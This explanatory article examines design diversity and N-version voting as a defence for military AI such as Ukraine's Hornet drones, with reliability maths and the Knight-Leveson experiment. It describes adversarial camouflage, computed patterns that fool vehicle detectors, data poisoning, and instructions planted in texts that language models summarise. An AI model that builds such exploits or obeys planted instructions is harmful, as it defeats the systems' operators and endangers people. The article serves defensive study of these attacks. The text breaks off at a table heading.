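# Design diversity and N-version redundancy as a hedge against exploits of military AI

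## What is design diversity, and what would it protect military AI against?

Design diversity is the practice of using several components of different design to do the same job, so that they do not share flaws. Engineers have relied on it since the 1980s in railway signalling, airliners and nuclear reactors. It is now one proposed defence for military AI, because when thousands of weapons run the same model, a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest.

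In the spring of 2026, Ukraine began using the Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a reported price of $6,000, against Russian supply trucks far behind the front. An operator selects an object, which the drone's AI may have flagged, and the drone flies itself into it. By early June, pictures were circulating of Russian trucks painted in bold black and white stripes. Experts told RFE/RL, in *Zebra Trucks*, that the paint was meant to confuse the AI. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explained why it might work. A recognition model learns from a very large number of labelled pictures which colours, patterns and textures go with which label, so it will do worse on a striped truck if none of those pictures shows one.

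Paint is worth trying because a single pattern could fool thousands of drones. Channel 24's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026) reports that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to 2 September 2026, citing the defence publisher Janes and an unnamed Ukrainian defence source. Janes reports that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, developed that system in-house. It is plausible that all these drones carry the same model, since one company makes them, though software updates may leave a few versions in service at once. If they do share a model, a pattern that makes one Hornet overlook a truck will make the others overlook it too, and sending more drones will not provide an independent check on what is on the road.

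It is unclear whether the stripes have saved any trucks. *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (Lrytas, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express has doubts, because humans still choose the targets and an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the paint. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation programme, also told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the tactic was more effective than many realise, but would not work for long. Ukraine's suppliers would have to retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern, forcing them to retrain it again. A truck with swirls instead of stripes had already appeared.

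A monoculture is a population of systems that share a component, and therefore its weaknesses. Systems that look different from outside can still form one. The Christian Science Monitor reported in November 2024 that NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that sells automated targeting software to drone manufacturers, had sold over 15,000 units. Drones from different factories, with different frames and motors, can therefore share the same recognition software. Different products from one company can also share components. Rozouvan (2026), in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, describes a smaller drone from the Hornet's maker whose AI proposes targets for a human to choose from. If the two products share recognition software, one exploit could affect both.

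### From spare parts to different designs

*Diversity and Adjudication* (Boiten, 2015) distinguishes replication, which means running several identical copies in parallel, from diversity, which means using several different implementations of one specification. Replication is the older idea, and it works very well against certain kinds of failure.

Computer engineers of the 1950s and 1960s worried about parts that wore out. John von Neumann had proposed running three identical units side by side and passing their outputs to a "majority organ", now called a voter, which delivers whatever output at least two of the three agree on. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out the scheme for computers in space and in certain military uses, where nobody could make repairs during operation. They considered a machine with only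 a 37 percent chance of running for its required time without a failure. They calculated that splitting it into 67 modules, triplicating each one and putting voters between them would raise that chance to 95 percent, but would make the machine about 3.2 times the size.

Voters can also fail, so the design triplicated them too. The same concern still applies today, and Boiten warns that a complicated rule for combining outputs may defeat the purpose of having several outputs, because the rule itself can go wrong.

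The calculation assumes, as Lyons and Vanderkulk state, that the modules fail independently. This is reasonable for worn-out components, because a resistor burning out in one unit does not affect the resistors in the other two. But a design mistake is present in all three units from the start, and the same input triggers it in all three at once. The three outputs then agree, so the voter passes on the wrong answer.

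Software doesn't wear out, so nearly all of its faults are of this second sort, and running three copies of a program doesn't protect against them. In the late 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a remedy they named N-version programming. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the programs run on the same input, and a voter compares the results. Each program is a version, and N is the number of versions.

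Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, separates two hopes for this method. The weaker hope is that separate teams will make different mistakes, so that coincident failures (two or more versions failing on the same input) become less common. The stronger hope is that the versions will fail independently, like von Neumann's hardware, so that an engineer can multiply their failure rates together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs and found that the versions did not fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same for programs written by AI, although a majority vote of three still failed less often than a single program. Most claims made for diversity in AI depend on one of these two hopes, often without specifying which.

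### Voting on one input, or mixing the fleet

A military force can deploy several models in two ways, and people who recommend "diversity" do not always say which they mean.

An N-version system runs all its versions on the same input and combines their outputs. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes a civilian example, in which several image classifiers receive the same picture and vote on what the sign is. The vote is decided either by simple majority or by giving more weight to the more confident or more reliable models. A drone built this way would carry three recognisers and a component to combine their votes.

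In a mixed fleet, each unit carries one version, different units carry different ones, and there is no voting between versions. This hedges against an exploit only where the different versions can do the same job. Ukraine has something close to a mixed fleet, since it flies drones with AI from more than one maker. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use an autonomous drone from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres of the flight. But that product is a small first-person-view drone, while Ukraine sends the Hornet after trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front, so it could not simply replace the Hornet if stripes defeated the Hornet.

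The two arrangements behave differently under attack. A hypothetical fleet of 9,000 drones could use three models, A, B and C, in either arrangement. In the N-version fleet, every drone carries all three models and follows the majority decision. In the mixed fleet, each drone carries only one model, with 3,000 drones per model.

If the enemy finds a paint pattern that hides trucks from model A only, the N-version fleet loses nothing, because B and C outvote A on every drone. The mixed fleet loses the use of 3,000 drones against those trucks and keeps 6,000. If the pattern works on both A and B, the N-version fleet loses the use of all 9,000, since the majority on every drone is now wrong, while the mixed fleet still has the 3,000 that carry C. Voting therefore protects the whole fleet until an exploit works on a majority of the models, whereas a mixed fleet loses some of its drones with each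 model the exploit works on.

The comparison changes again when an exploit causes a wrong strike rather than preventing a right one. If some marking makes model A mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, the voters block the error, but 3,000 drones in the mixed fleet will make it. Each model added to that fleet also adds its own mistakes of this kind. A force that mainly fears missing targets could reasonably prefer a different arrangement from one that mainly fears hitting the wrong ones.

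### What can differ between two models

Systems described as "independently built" can differ a lot or very little. The easiest approach is to train the same architecture (the layout of the network) on the same data from different random starting values, which produces networks with different internal numbers. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) lists this among its ways of avoiding identical copies that "could all fail in the same way", along with training on different subsets of the data and using different architectures, such as a neural network, a decision tree and a system of hand-written rules.

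Training data matters because networks trained on the same footage can share its gaps. The Hornet's AI learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, according to a Janes weapons expert quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). If that footage contains no zebra-striped trucks, none of ten networks trained on it will have learned what one looks like, whatever random values they started from. A different architecture may help a little if it relies more on a truck's shape than on its surface. Footage from another source helps only if it shows painted trucks.

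Using different sensing modalities provides a deeper kind of diversity because each relies on its own physical principle. Modalities include visible light, infrared, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). A thermal camera registers heat, so paint that transforms a truck's appearance in daylight may hardly show, as Defence Express pointed out about the stripes. Nuclear engineers have long taken a similar approach. Bishop gives the example of a reactor protected by shutdown rods, borated water and a concrete containment, which work in physically different ways and so have few ways to fail for the same reason. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate or decision.

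Models can also come from different vendors. This is the easiest difference for a ministry to write into a contract and the hardest to interpret. Two companies will usually have different staff and code, but they may have trained their models on the same public images, started from the same freely available base model, or bought the same targeting module from a firm like NORDA Dynamics. A buyer therefore has to find out separately what differs between the models.

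### The kinds of exploit

An exploit is a repeatable way for an enemy to make a system fail through its inputs, its training data or its code. If a model misses every truck with a certain pattern on its roof, for example, the enemy can use that flaw at will, whereas missing one truck in fog is just an error.

Researchers have studied altered inputs more than any other kind of exploit. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model misread it. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) sorts adversarial examples aimed at object detectors by how much of the object they change: faint noise that humans would not notice, a patch on one part, or a new appearance for the whole object. To add faint noise, an attacker usually needs access to the digital image, which an enemy on the ground does not have.

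Physical markings and decoys need no such access. Russia had tried them well before the zebra trucks. It laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft, which made it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane, according to Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. It also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on bare concrete to attract missiles. These look like guesswork, but a better-equipped enemy can compute a pattern. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes how Zhang and colleagues did this for vehicles. They put a camouflaged vehicle into a simulator, ran a detector on the image, and trained a second network to predict how well the detector would do against any given camouflage. Then they searched for the camouflage with the lowest predicted score, and alternated between training and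 searching. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* points out that camouflage designed in a simulator does not always work on a real vehicle, because simulated scenes differ from real ones and contain only a limited set of vehicle shapes.

Data poisoning happens before a model is fielded. The attacker adds manipulated examples to the training data. The results could range from missed targets to friendly forces marked as hostile (Saltini, 2024, *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*). Two versions trained on the same poisoned data can both end up with the flaw, however different their architectures.

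Military staffs may use language models to summarise reports or sift captured documents. An enemy can plant instructions in a text that a model will process, and the model may follow them instead of treating them as material to summarise.

Finally, military AI can have ordinary software flaws, such as a bug in the program that decodes the video or a weak password on the server that sends out updates. Saltini mentions ransomware and attacks that overload a system, such as one that manages supplies, until it stops, and adds that these methods are not unique to AI. If three recognisers run on one computer, an enemy who hijacks it can compromise all three, however good and different they are.

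### An enemy who chooses the input

A shared weakness is a flaw common to several versions that lets one cause defeat them all. The value of design diversity to a military depends on whether versions built separately also fail separately when an enemy chooses the input.

The last condition makes the military case harder than that of a reactor or an airliner. Those systems face inputs that arise in ordinary operation, so if two versions fail together on very few of them, the danger is small and an engineer may be able to estimate it. An enemy chooses inputs deliberately. If any paint pattern defeats both models, however rare such patterns are, the enemy needs to find it only once and can then put it on every truck. The protection therefore depends on how much work it takes to find an input that defeats both.

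Defeating the three models may take less work than their separate construction suggests. An attacker who has no copy of the target can practise on a surrogate model of his own, and attacks built on one model sometimes succeed on another, which researchers call transfer. Stealing information about the real model makes the task easier still, and Saltini expects that greater knowledge of a model will lead attackers to further exploits. The defence therefore has to be tested against an adaptive attack, which is built with knowledge of the defence. Here, the attacker would know that there are three models and a voter, and would search for a single pattern that fools enough of them to decide the vote. It is not enough to show that the models disagree on ordinary photographs, or that a pattern made for one of them fails on the other two.

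## How much is independent failure worth, and what does a shared weakness take away?

Suppose three recognisers each misread one picture in ten, and a voter follows the majority. If they fail independently, the majority is wrong on about three pictures in a hundred. If all three misread the same pictures, the majority is still wrong on one in ten, and the two extra recognisers don't reduce errors at all. The value of voting therefore depends on how much the failures overlap.

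### The gain from independence

The vote goes wrong when at least two of the three versions fail. Let p be the chance that a version fails on an input. The chance that one particular pair fails while the third version works is p²(1 − p), and there are three possible pairs. The chance that all three fail is p³. Adding these up gives the chance that the majority fails:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

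For p = 0.1, this comes to 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028. The formula counts any two failures as a failed vote, even if the two wrong answers differ. A voter could detect such a disagreement, but it would then need a rule for what to do next.

Voting helps much more when the versions are reliable. It cuts the failure rate by a factor of 3.6 when p is 0.1, and by a factor of more than 300 when p is 0.001. At p = 0.5 it makes no difference. At p = 0.6 the majority fails 64.8 percent of the time, so a single version would do better.

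Engineers who wrongly assume independence will accept parts that are too unreliable. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of a hardware system that takes a majority vote of three components and must fail less than once in a thousand uses. Each component could fail 1.8 percent of the time if failures were independent, but must fail less than 0.5 percent of the time under a realistic allowance for failures with a common cause.

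### Some inputs are harder than others

Teams that never communicate can still build versions that fail on the same inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, a NASA report by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), explains why with a model that has two random draws. One draw picks a version from the population of versions that programmers might have written to the same specification. The other picks an input, according to how often each input comes up in use. The difficulty of an input x, θ(x), is the proportion of the population that fails on x.

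Now draw two versions separately and give them both the input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), and one version's failure on x doesn't change the other's chances, so both fail with probability θ(x)². This is about as independent as two teams could possibly be. But the overall rate of coincident failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, and the average of a square is larger than the square of the average whenever the quantity varies:

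chance that both fail = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the average failure rate of a single version, so the first term is what an engineer would get by multiplying the two versions' failure rates. Var(θ), the variance of the difficulty, can't be negative. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose 2 percent of the pictures a recogniser receives show trucks half hidden by smoke. Each version of the recogniser has a 50 percent chance of failing on any one of these pictures and never fails on the rest.

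- One version fails on 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 percent of pictures.
- If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.01 percent of pictures. They actually do so on 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5 percent, which is fifty times as often.
- On a smoky picture, three versions can succeed or fail in eight equally likely combinations, and at least two versions fail in four of them. The majority is therefore wrong on half the smoky pictures, or 1 percent of all pictures.

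So the vote of three is no better than a single version. Before any results are known, the second version has a 1 percent chance of failing. If the first version fails, the picture must be smoky, and the second version's chance of failing rises to 50 percent. Littlewood makes the same point with a computer-controlled aircraft. Landing in severe wind shear is harder to program correctly than flying level in perfect conditions, so if one version fails, the input was probably hard and the other version is more likely to fail too.

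Versions that rarely fail can still fail together more often than chance alone would produce. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures in any version, and no input causes more than 10 percent of versions to fail. A typical version fails twice in 10,000 uses. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to keep the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, but under the model it takes seventeen. Voting still helps, since five versions together fail about a hundred times less often than one. Nobody had measured how difficulty varies across inputs, so Eckhardt and Lee chose numbers that seemed reasonable.

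θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, is very hard to measure. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that estimating it for a single input would take many independently developed versions, which no real project has. A buyer therefore can't argue that two versions with failure rates of one in a thousand make a pair with a failure rate of one in a million; somebody has to test the pair. Experiments with many versions do find more joint failures than independence would give, as the model predicts: the AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* failed together on 429 test inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

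Repairs can also change how much the versions' failures overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Similarly, if a ministry sent all its suppliers the same new pictures of striped trucks, each model would improve, but the models might share more of their remaining mistakes.

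### Giving the versions different hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from one population, so that what is hard for one is hard for all. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption. If developers build one version by method A and another by method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

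chance that both fail = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. A pair with negative covariance fails together less often than two versions that fail independently.

The smoke example can show how little two models' weaknesses can overlap before the pair does worse than independent models would. Suppose method A's models fail half the time on smoky pictures, method B's models fail half the time on snowy ones, and each kind makes up 2 percent of all pictures. If no picture is both smoky and snowy, a model from A and a model from B never fail together. If some pictures are both, the pair does better than independence only while these make up less than 0.04 percent of all pictures, or a fiftieth of the smoky ones. Above that, the failures are positively correlated,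 but the pair is still better than two models built by method A unless every smoky picture is also snowy.

Failures can be negatively correlated. Bishop describes two reactor protection programs with faults in similar functions, where the correct output was either 1 or 0. One function failed only by producing a 1 and the other only by producing a 0, so they could never both be wrong at once. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. They also warn that a second method, B, might be different from the first, A, but worse. If B's models fail often enough, they will fail on many of the inputs that are hard for A, and two A models would be better than one of each.

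Littlewood and colleagues note that when three versions decide by majority vote, mixing methods can be worse than using one method throughout, even if all the methods are equally reliable. For example, suppose night, smoke and snow each account for 1 percent of pictures, with no overlap. Method A's models always fail at night and in smoke, method B's in smoke and snow, and method C's in snow and at night. Each model fails on 2 percent of pictures, and so does a vote among three A models. A vote among one model of each kind fails on 3 percent, because two of the models are wrong in each of the three conditions. A buyer who checks only for flaws common to all three models will miss this, because two wrong models are enough to make the vote wrong.

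### When an enemy chooses the input

These calculations weight each input by how often it comes up, but an enemy will look for inputs where θ is high. The table gives four hypothetical recognition tasks in which a single version fails 1 percent of the time in ordinary use, with the difficulty spread differently across inputs in each task.

| Difficulty | Majority of three fails, ordinary use | One version fails, hardest inputs only | Majority of three fails, hardest inputs only |
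|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every input | 0.03% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 on 10% of inputs | 0.28% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 on 2% of inputs | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 on 1% of inputs | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary testing of a single model would give the same result for all four tasks, yet an enemy who knows the hard inputs will succeed 1 percent of the time in the first task and every time in the last. His success depends on the most difficult input he can find, and the average difficulty is a poor guide to that. Voting still helps if no input defeats more than a small share of versions, but adding versions helps the enemy if he can find inputs that defeat more than half of them.

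Even the 50 percent in the third row may be too optimistic. It is the chance of failure before anyone knows which versions the military has bought. Once the three models are in the field, a given picture either always defeats the vote or never does, assuming the models always give the same answer to the same picture. An enemy who can test pictures on the models, or on good copies, can keep only the ones that work.

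Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability applies even though attacks are deliberate. The defender doesn't know what the attacker will try or when, and probability is a way to reason about that uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini do accept that deliberate attacks differ from accidents. Intruders who find a hole, for instance, may use it intensively until somebody fixes it, so the time until the first successful intrusion needs separate treatment from what happens afterwards.

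They also recommend measuring a defence separately against each type of attack, because attackers control the mix of attacks. They apply this to pairs of programs that detect network intruders, but the method would work for recognisers too. Suppose model A misses 40 percent of painted trucks and 2 percent of trucks under netting, while model B misses 2 percent of painted trucks and 40 percent of netted ones. A drone carries both and alerts its operator if either model detects a truck. If the models fail independently within each type, both miss a truck 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.8 percent of the time, whether the enemy uses paint or netting. If B also missed 40 percent of painted trucks, the enemy would choose paint, and both models would miss a truck 16 percent of the time.

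The 0.8 percent figure still assumes that the models fail independently. However strongly their failures are correlated, though, the pair can't miss more trucks of a given type than the better model for that type does, so in the first case it misses at most 2 percent of either type. Complementary strengths are therefore a better basis for a security claim than independence, although the 2 percent limit covers only the types of attack that somebody thought to test.

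Diversity can also make an attack harder. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied a motor controller that sends its signals over three encrypted channels and follows the majority. To forge a command, an attacker has to control two channels. If all three use the same key, trying 20 percent of the possible keys gives him a 20 percent chance of success. Using different keys more than triples the number of attempts he needs for that chance, and multiplies the number he needs for a 2 percent chance by almost ten. But if he has the resources to try every key, different keys only double his work. Different keys therefore add much more protection when the encryption is already strong than when it is weak.

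Two image models might similarly increase the effort an enemy needs, if each required a separate exploit. But the keys in this example are chosen independently, so finding one doesn't help an attacker find the next. Gashi and colleagues note that the result may change if the first key contains useful information about the second. If two models learned from similar pictures, an exploit for one may well help an attacker find an exploit for the other.

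### Dividing a fleet among three models

Suppose the enemy facing the hypothetical fleet of 9,000 drones has a 20 percent chance of finding an exploit that defeats any given model. If all the drones carry the same model, he has a 20 percent chance of defeating all of them and an 80 percent chance of defeating none. The table compares this with the mixed fleet (3,000 drones per model) and the voting fleet. It assumes that his chances against the three models are independent and that he can apply every exploit he finds to the same truck.

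| Share of the fleet defeated | One model | Mixed fleet | Three models voting on every drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 51.2% | 89.6% |
| One third | 0 | 38.4% | 0 |
| Two thirds | 0 | 9.6% | 0 |
| All | 20% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Average loss | 20% | 20% | 10.4% |

Mixing the fleet changes the spread of outcomes but not the average loss, because each drone still carries one model, which the enemy still has a 20 percent chance of defeating. The chance of losing every drone drops from 20 percent to 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, while the chance of losing at least one model's drones rises from 20 percent to 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 percent.

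Whether that is a good trade depends on how many drones the mission needs. If 3,000 are enough, the mixed fleet succeeds 99.2 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the single model. If the mission needs 6,000, the mixed fleet succeeds 89.6 percent of the time. If it needs all 9,000, that falls to 51.2 percent, and the single model is the better choice.

Voting reduces the average loss, but it leaves a 10.4 percent chance of losing every drone, thirteen times the mixed fleet's. A military that could survive losing a third of its drones but not all of them might therefore prefer the mixed fleet. Littlewood and colleagues similarly point out that the buyer of a voting system gets one particular system, not the average of all those that could have been built. In their hypothetical example, adding a second version only halves the average failure rate, but the failure rate that a buyer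 could rule out with 99 percent confidence falls to a tenth.

The 48.8 percent chance that at least one of three models is defeated matters most when a single defeated model can harm the whole force. Gashi and colleagues considered this for their three-channel controller, where an attacker needs two channels to forge commands but only one to read secret data. If all channels use the same encryption product, and it has a 20 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the risks of forged commands and of a leak are both 20 percent. If each channel uses a different product with an independent 20 percent chance of such a flaw, the risk of forged commands drops to 10.4 percent, but the risk of a leak rises to 48.8 percent. By their weighting, diversity is worthwhile here only if forged commands would do more than three times as much harm as a leak. A mixed fleet faces the same problem if hijacking one kind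 of drone would expose the plans of all the others.

The enemy's 20 percent chance against a model is also unlikely to stay fixed when a force goes from one model to three. It could fall because the enemy has to divide his effort among three targets, but it could also rise because the military has to divide its testing budget.

A shared weakness changes the results much more. Suppose a tenth of the risk to each model (2 percentage points of the 20) comes from an exploit that works on all three, and the rest is independent. The mixed fleet's chance of total loss is then 2.6 percent instead of 0.8. If half the risk is shared, that chance rises to 10.1 percent, while the voting fleet's chance of total loss rises only from 10.4 to 13.1 percent. The mixed fleet therefore loses most of its advantage over the voting fleet in avoiding total loss, and its average loss is still 20 percent.

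## Do independently written programs fail independently?

If some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs will fail together more often than they would by chance, but only an experiment can show how much more often. In the best-known experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson collected 27 programs that decide whether to fire an interceptor at an incoming missile and ran all of them on the same million inputs.

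### A million simulated radar readings

The task came from an aerospace company. Each program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checks them against fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given radius. Other inputs determine which conditions matter and how they combine, and the program signals a launch only if all the relevant combinations hold. Including intermediate results, it must produce 241 true-or-false values for each set of inputs.

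Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the program in Pascal from the same specification. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. They also gave everyone the same routine for comparing decimal numbers, because rounding might otherwise have led two correct programs to give different answers. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated test cases, since a common set might have filtered the same mistakes out of all of them.

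A 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases in an earlier study, provided the correct answers. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 values wrong. This standard is strict because a wrong intermediate value might not change the launch decision.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, just under 1 percent. On average, a program failed on 702. The million inputs represented unusual events, which Knight and Leveson estimated would take about twenty years to accumulate in real use.

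Based on the programs' individual failure counts, two or more would have failed on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives the same figure. Two or more actually failed on 1,255 inputs, which is 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

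Programs written on opposite sides of the country still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common. In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every fault shared by several programs had occurred at both universities.

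### Why strangers made the same mistakes

The 27 programs contained 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One came from checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by treating one point as a corner and measuring the angle between the lines to the other two. The angle is 180 degrees if the corner point lies between the others and zero if it lies at one end. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

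Programs that share a mistake can still fail on different inputs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves. This is true in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, rounding can change the result in borderline cases. The assumption caused each program to fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused more than one program to fail on only eight inputs.

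Different mistakes can also make programs fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson later reported that many of the faults behind the coincident failures in their experiment had seemed unrelated, and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs. Comparing two programs' source code is therefore a poor way to estimate how often they will fail together.

Knight and Leveson thought it unlikely that an unclear specification had caused the shared faults, because they had rewritten the specification after an earlier study exposed ambiguities in it, and because none of the shared faults seemed to come from its wording. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, which fits the idea that some parts of a problem are difficult for almost everyone. They also suggested that compilers and testing may catch one-off mistakes more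 easily than common ones, so that a disproportionate number of the remaining faults are shared. They did not try to decide between these explanations.

Experience didn't prevent shared mistakes either. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, wrote a program containing several faults that also appeared in other participants' programs.

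### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a co-inventor of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the experiment as a test of their method. Almost five years after first presenting the result, Knight and Leveson quoted the critics and answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson chose the quotations, so the critics' case may have been stronger than it appears in the reply.

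The main complaint was that the students had not done proper N-version programming. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method Avizienis had published, and that the students had tested their own programs before the acceptance test. They added that their programs failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, compared with 27 percent in an earlier experiment by Kelly, but conceded that Kelly's 100 inputs might have been unusually difficult.

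A more disciplined process might still have reduced the number of shared faults, as Avizienis conjectured. But nobody had run a controlled experiment to show it, and there was some evidence against it. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had studied eight versions of a program and found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggested this was because mistakes that come naturally to programmers probably also come naturally to the people who write the tests.

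The critics also pointed to a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which teams wrote six versions of flight-control software in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Avizienis and Lyu considered this result different from Knight and Leveson's. But the published papers reported no failure rates and no test of independence, and counting identical faults can't replace such a test, as the 1986 programs had already shown. Knight and Leveson added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the teams less freedom to write different programs.

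Joseph had a better argument about what counts as a failed vote. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority of the versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. Joseph argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the wrong versions agree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system which produces no result when it should has also failed. This is surely right for an interceptor, since the missile keeps coming while the system has no answer. But other systems can stop safely. The Swedish railway system that Knight and Leveson describe turns its signals red when its two programs disagree, so a failure that makes them disagree is safe. Knight and Leveson also checked whether voting on each of the 241 values separately would change their results, and it didn't.

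### NASA's twenty programs

NASA then sponsored a larger experiment, and Kelly, one of the critics, took part in it alongside Knight. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) analyses twenty versions of an aerospace program that sixty programmers at four universities had developed and certified. The program processes raw data from an inertial measurement unit, which senses an aircraft's motion. Knight and Leveson report that the average version failed on 0.6 percent of 921,000 inputs, and that the failures were again not independent. They also describe the development process as closely related to the one in the UCLA study, and this similarity weakens the claim that a better process would have produced independence.

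The causes of shared failure differed somewhat this time. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which appears to describe the same twenty programs, lists 61 faults, of which less than 12 percent were correlated across versions. The shared faults affected as many as fourteen versions. Most were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. Only two were difficult, and both resulted from ambiguities in the specification.

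Knight and Leveson had worked hard to remove such ambiguities, so their experiment may understate how often an ordinary specification leads several teams into the same mistake. *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* reports that the NASA teams submitted more than 200 questions about their specification. A military buyer can easily cause such shared mistakes. If a contract asks three vendors for a system that detects enemy vehicles but doesn't specify whether a burnt-out truck counts, the vendors may all make the same guess, and a vote among their systems will confirm that guess even if it is wrong.

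### The same task, given to AI

Coding agents, which use a language model to write and test software, have made extra versions cheap to develop. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus used five agent systems to have 23 models each write separate versions of the original interceptor specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test. Most of the rest produced no program or crashed immediately. Ron and his colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs.

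More than half of the programs (27) never failed. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected under independence. Differences in language and agent system, which a buyer might have relied on, gave little protection. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems. The agent systems came from several companies, so choosing two vendors would not have been enough to avoid the problem.

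The main cause was again a mistake in geometry. Three of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so a program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. For two of these conditions, many of the AI-written programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far too large. Suppose two echoes are 2 kilometres apart, and a third lies midway between them but 100 metres off the line. All three fit inside a circle of radius 1 kilometre, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 5 kilometres. A program that uses the larger circle may wrongly report that the points don't fit.

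Ron and his colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is a good explanation for a smaller group of failures, in which programs written by a Gemini model measured an angle in a way the specification arguably allowed. It is less convincing for the circle errors, because the specification requires a program to test whether the points can fit, and a program that calculates the wrong circle tests something else.

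The published totals also suggest that more than a third of the 48 programs shared this mistake. Of the 17,296 possible trios of programs, 5,452 produced a wrong majority at least once. If 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, 5,406 trios would contain at least two of them, which would account for almost all the trios that went wrong.

### How much voting gained

Voting reduced failures in all three experiments, but by very different amounts. The table gives the average number of failures per million inputs. The last column shows how many failures a vote of three would have had if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates.

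| Programs | One program | Vote of three | Vote of three, if independent |
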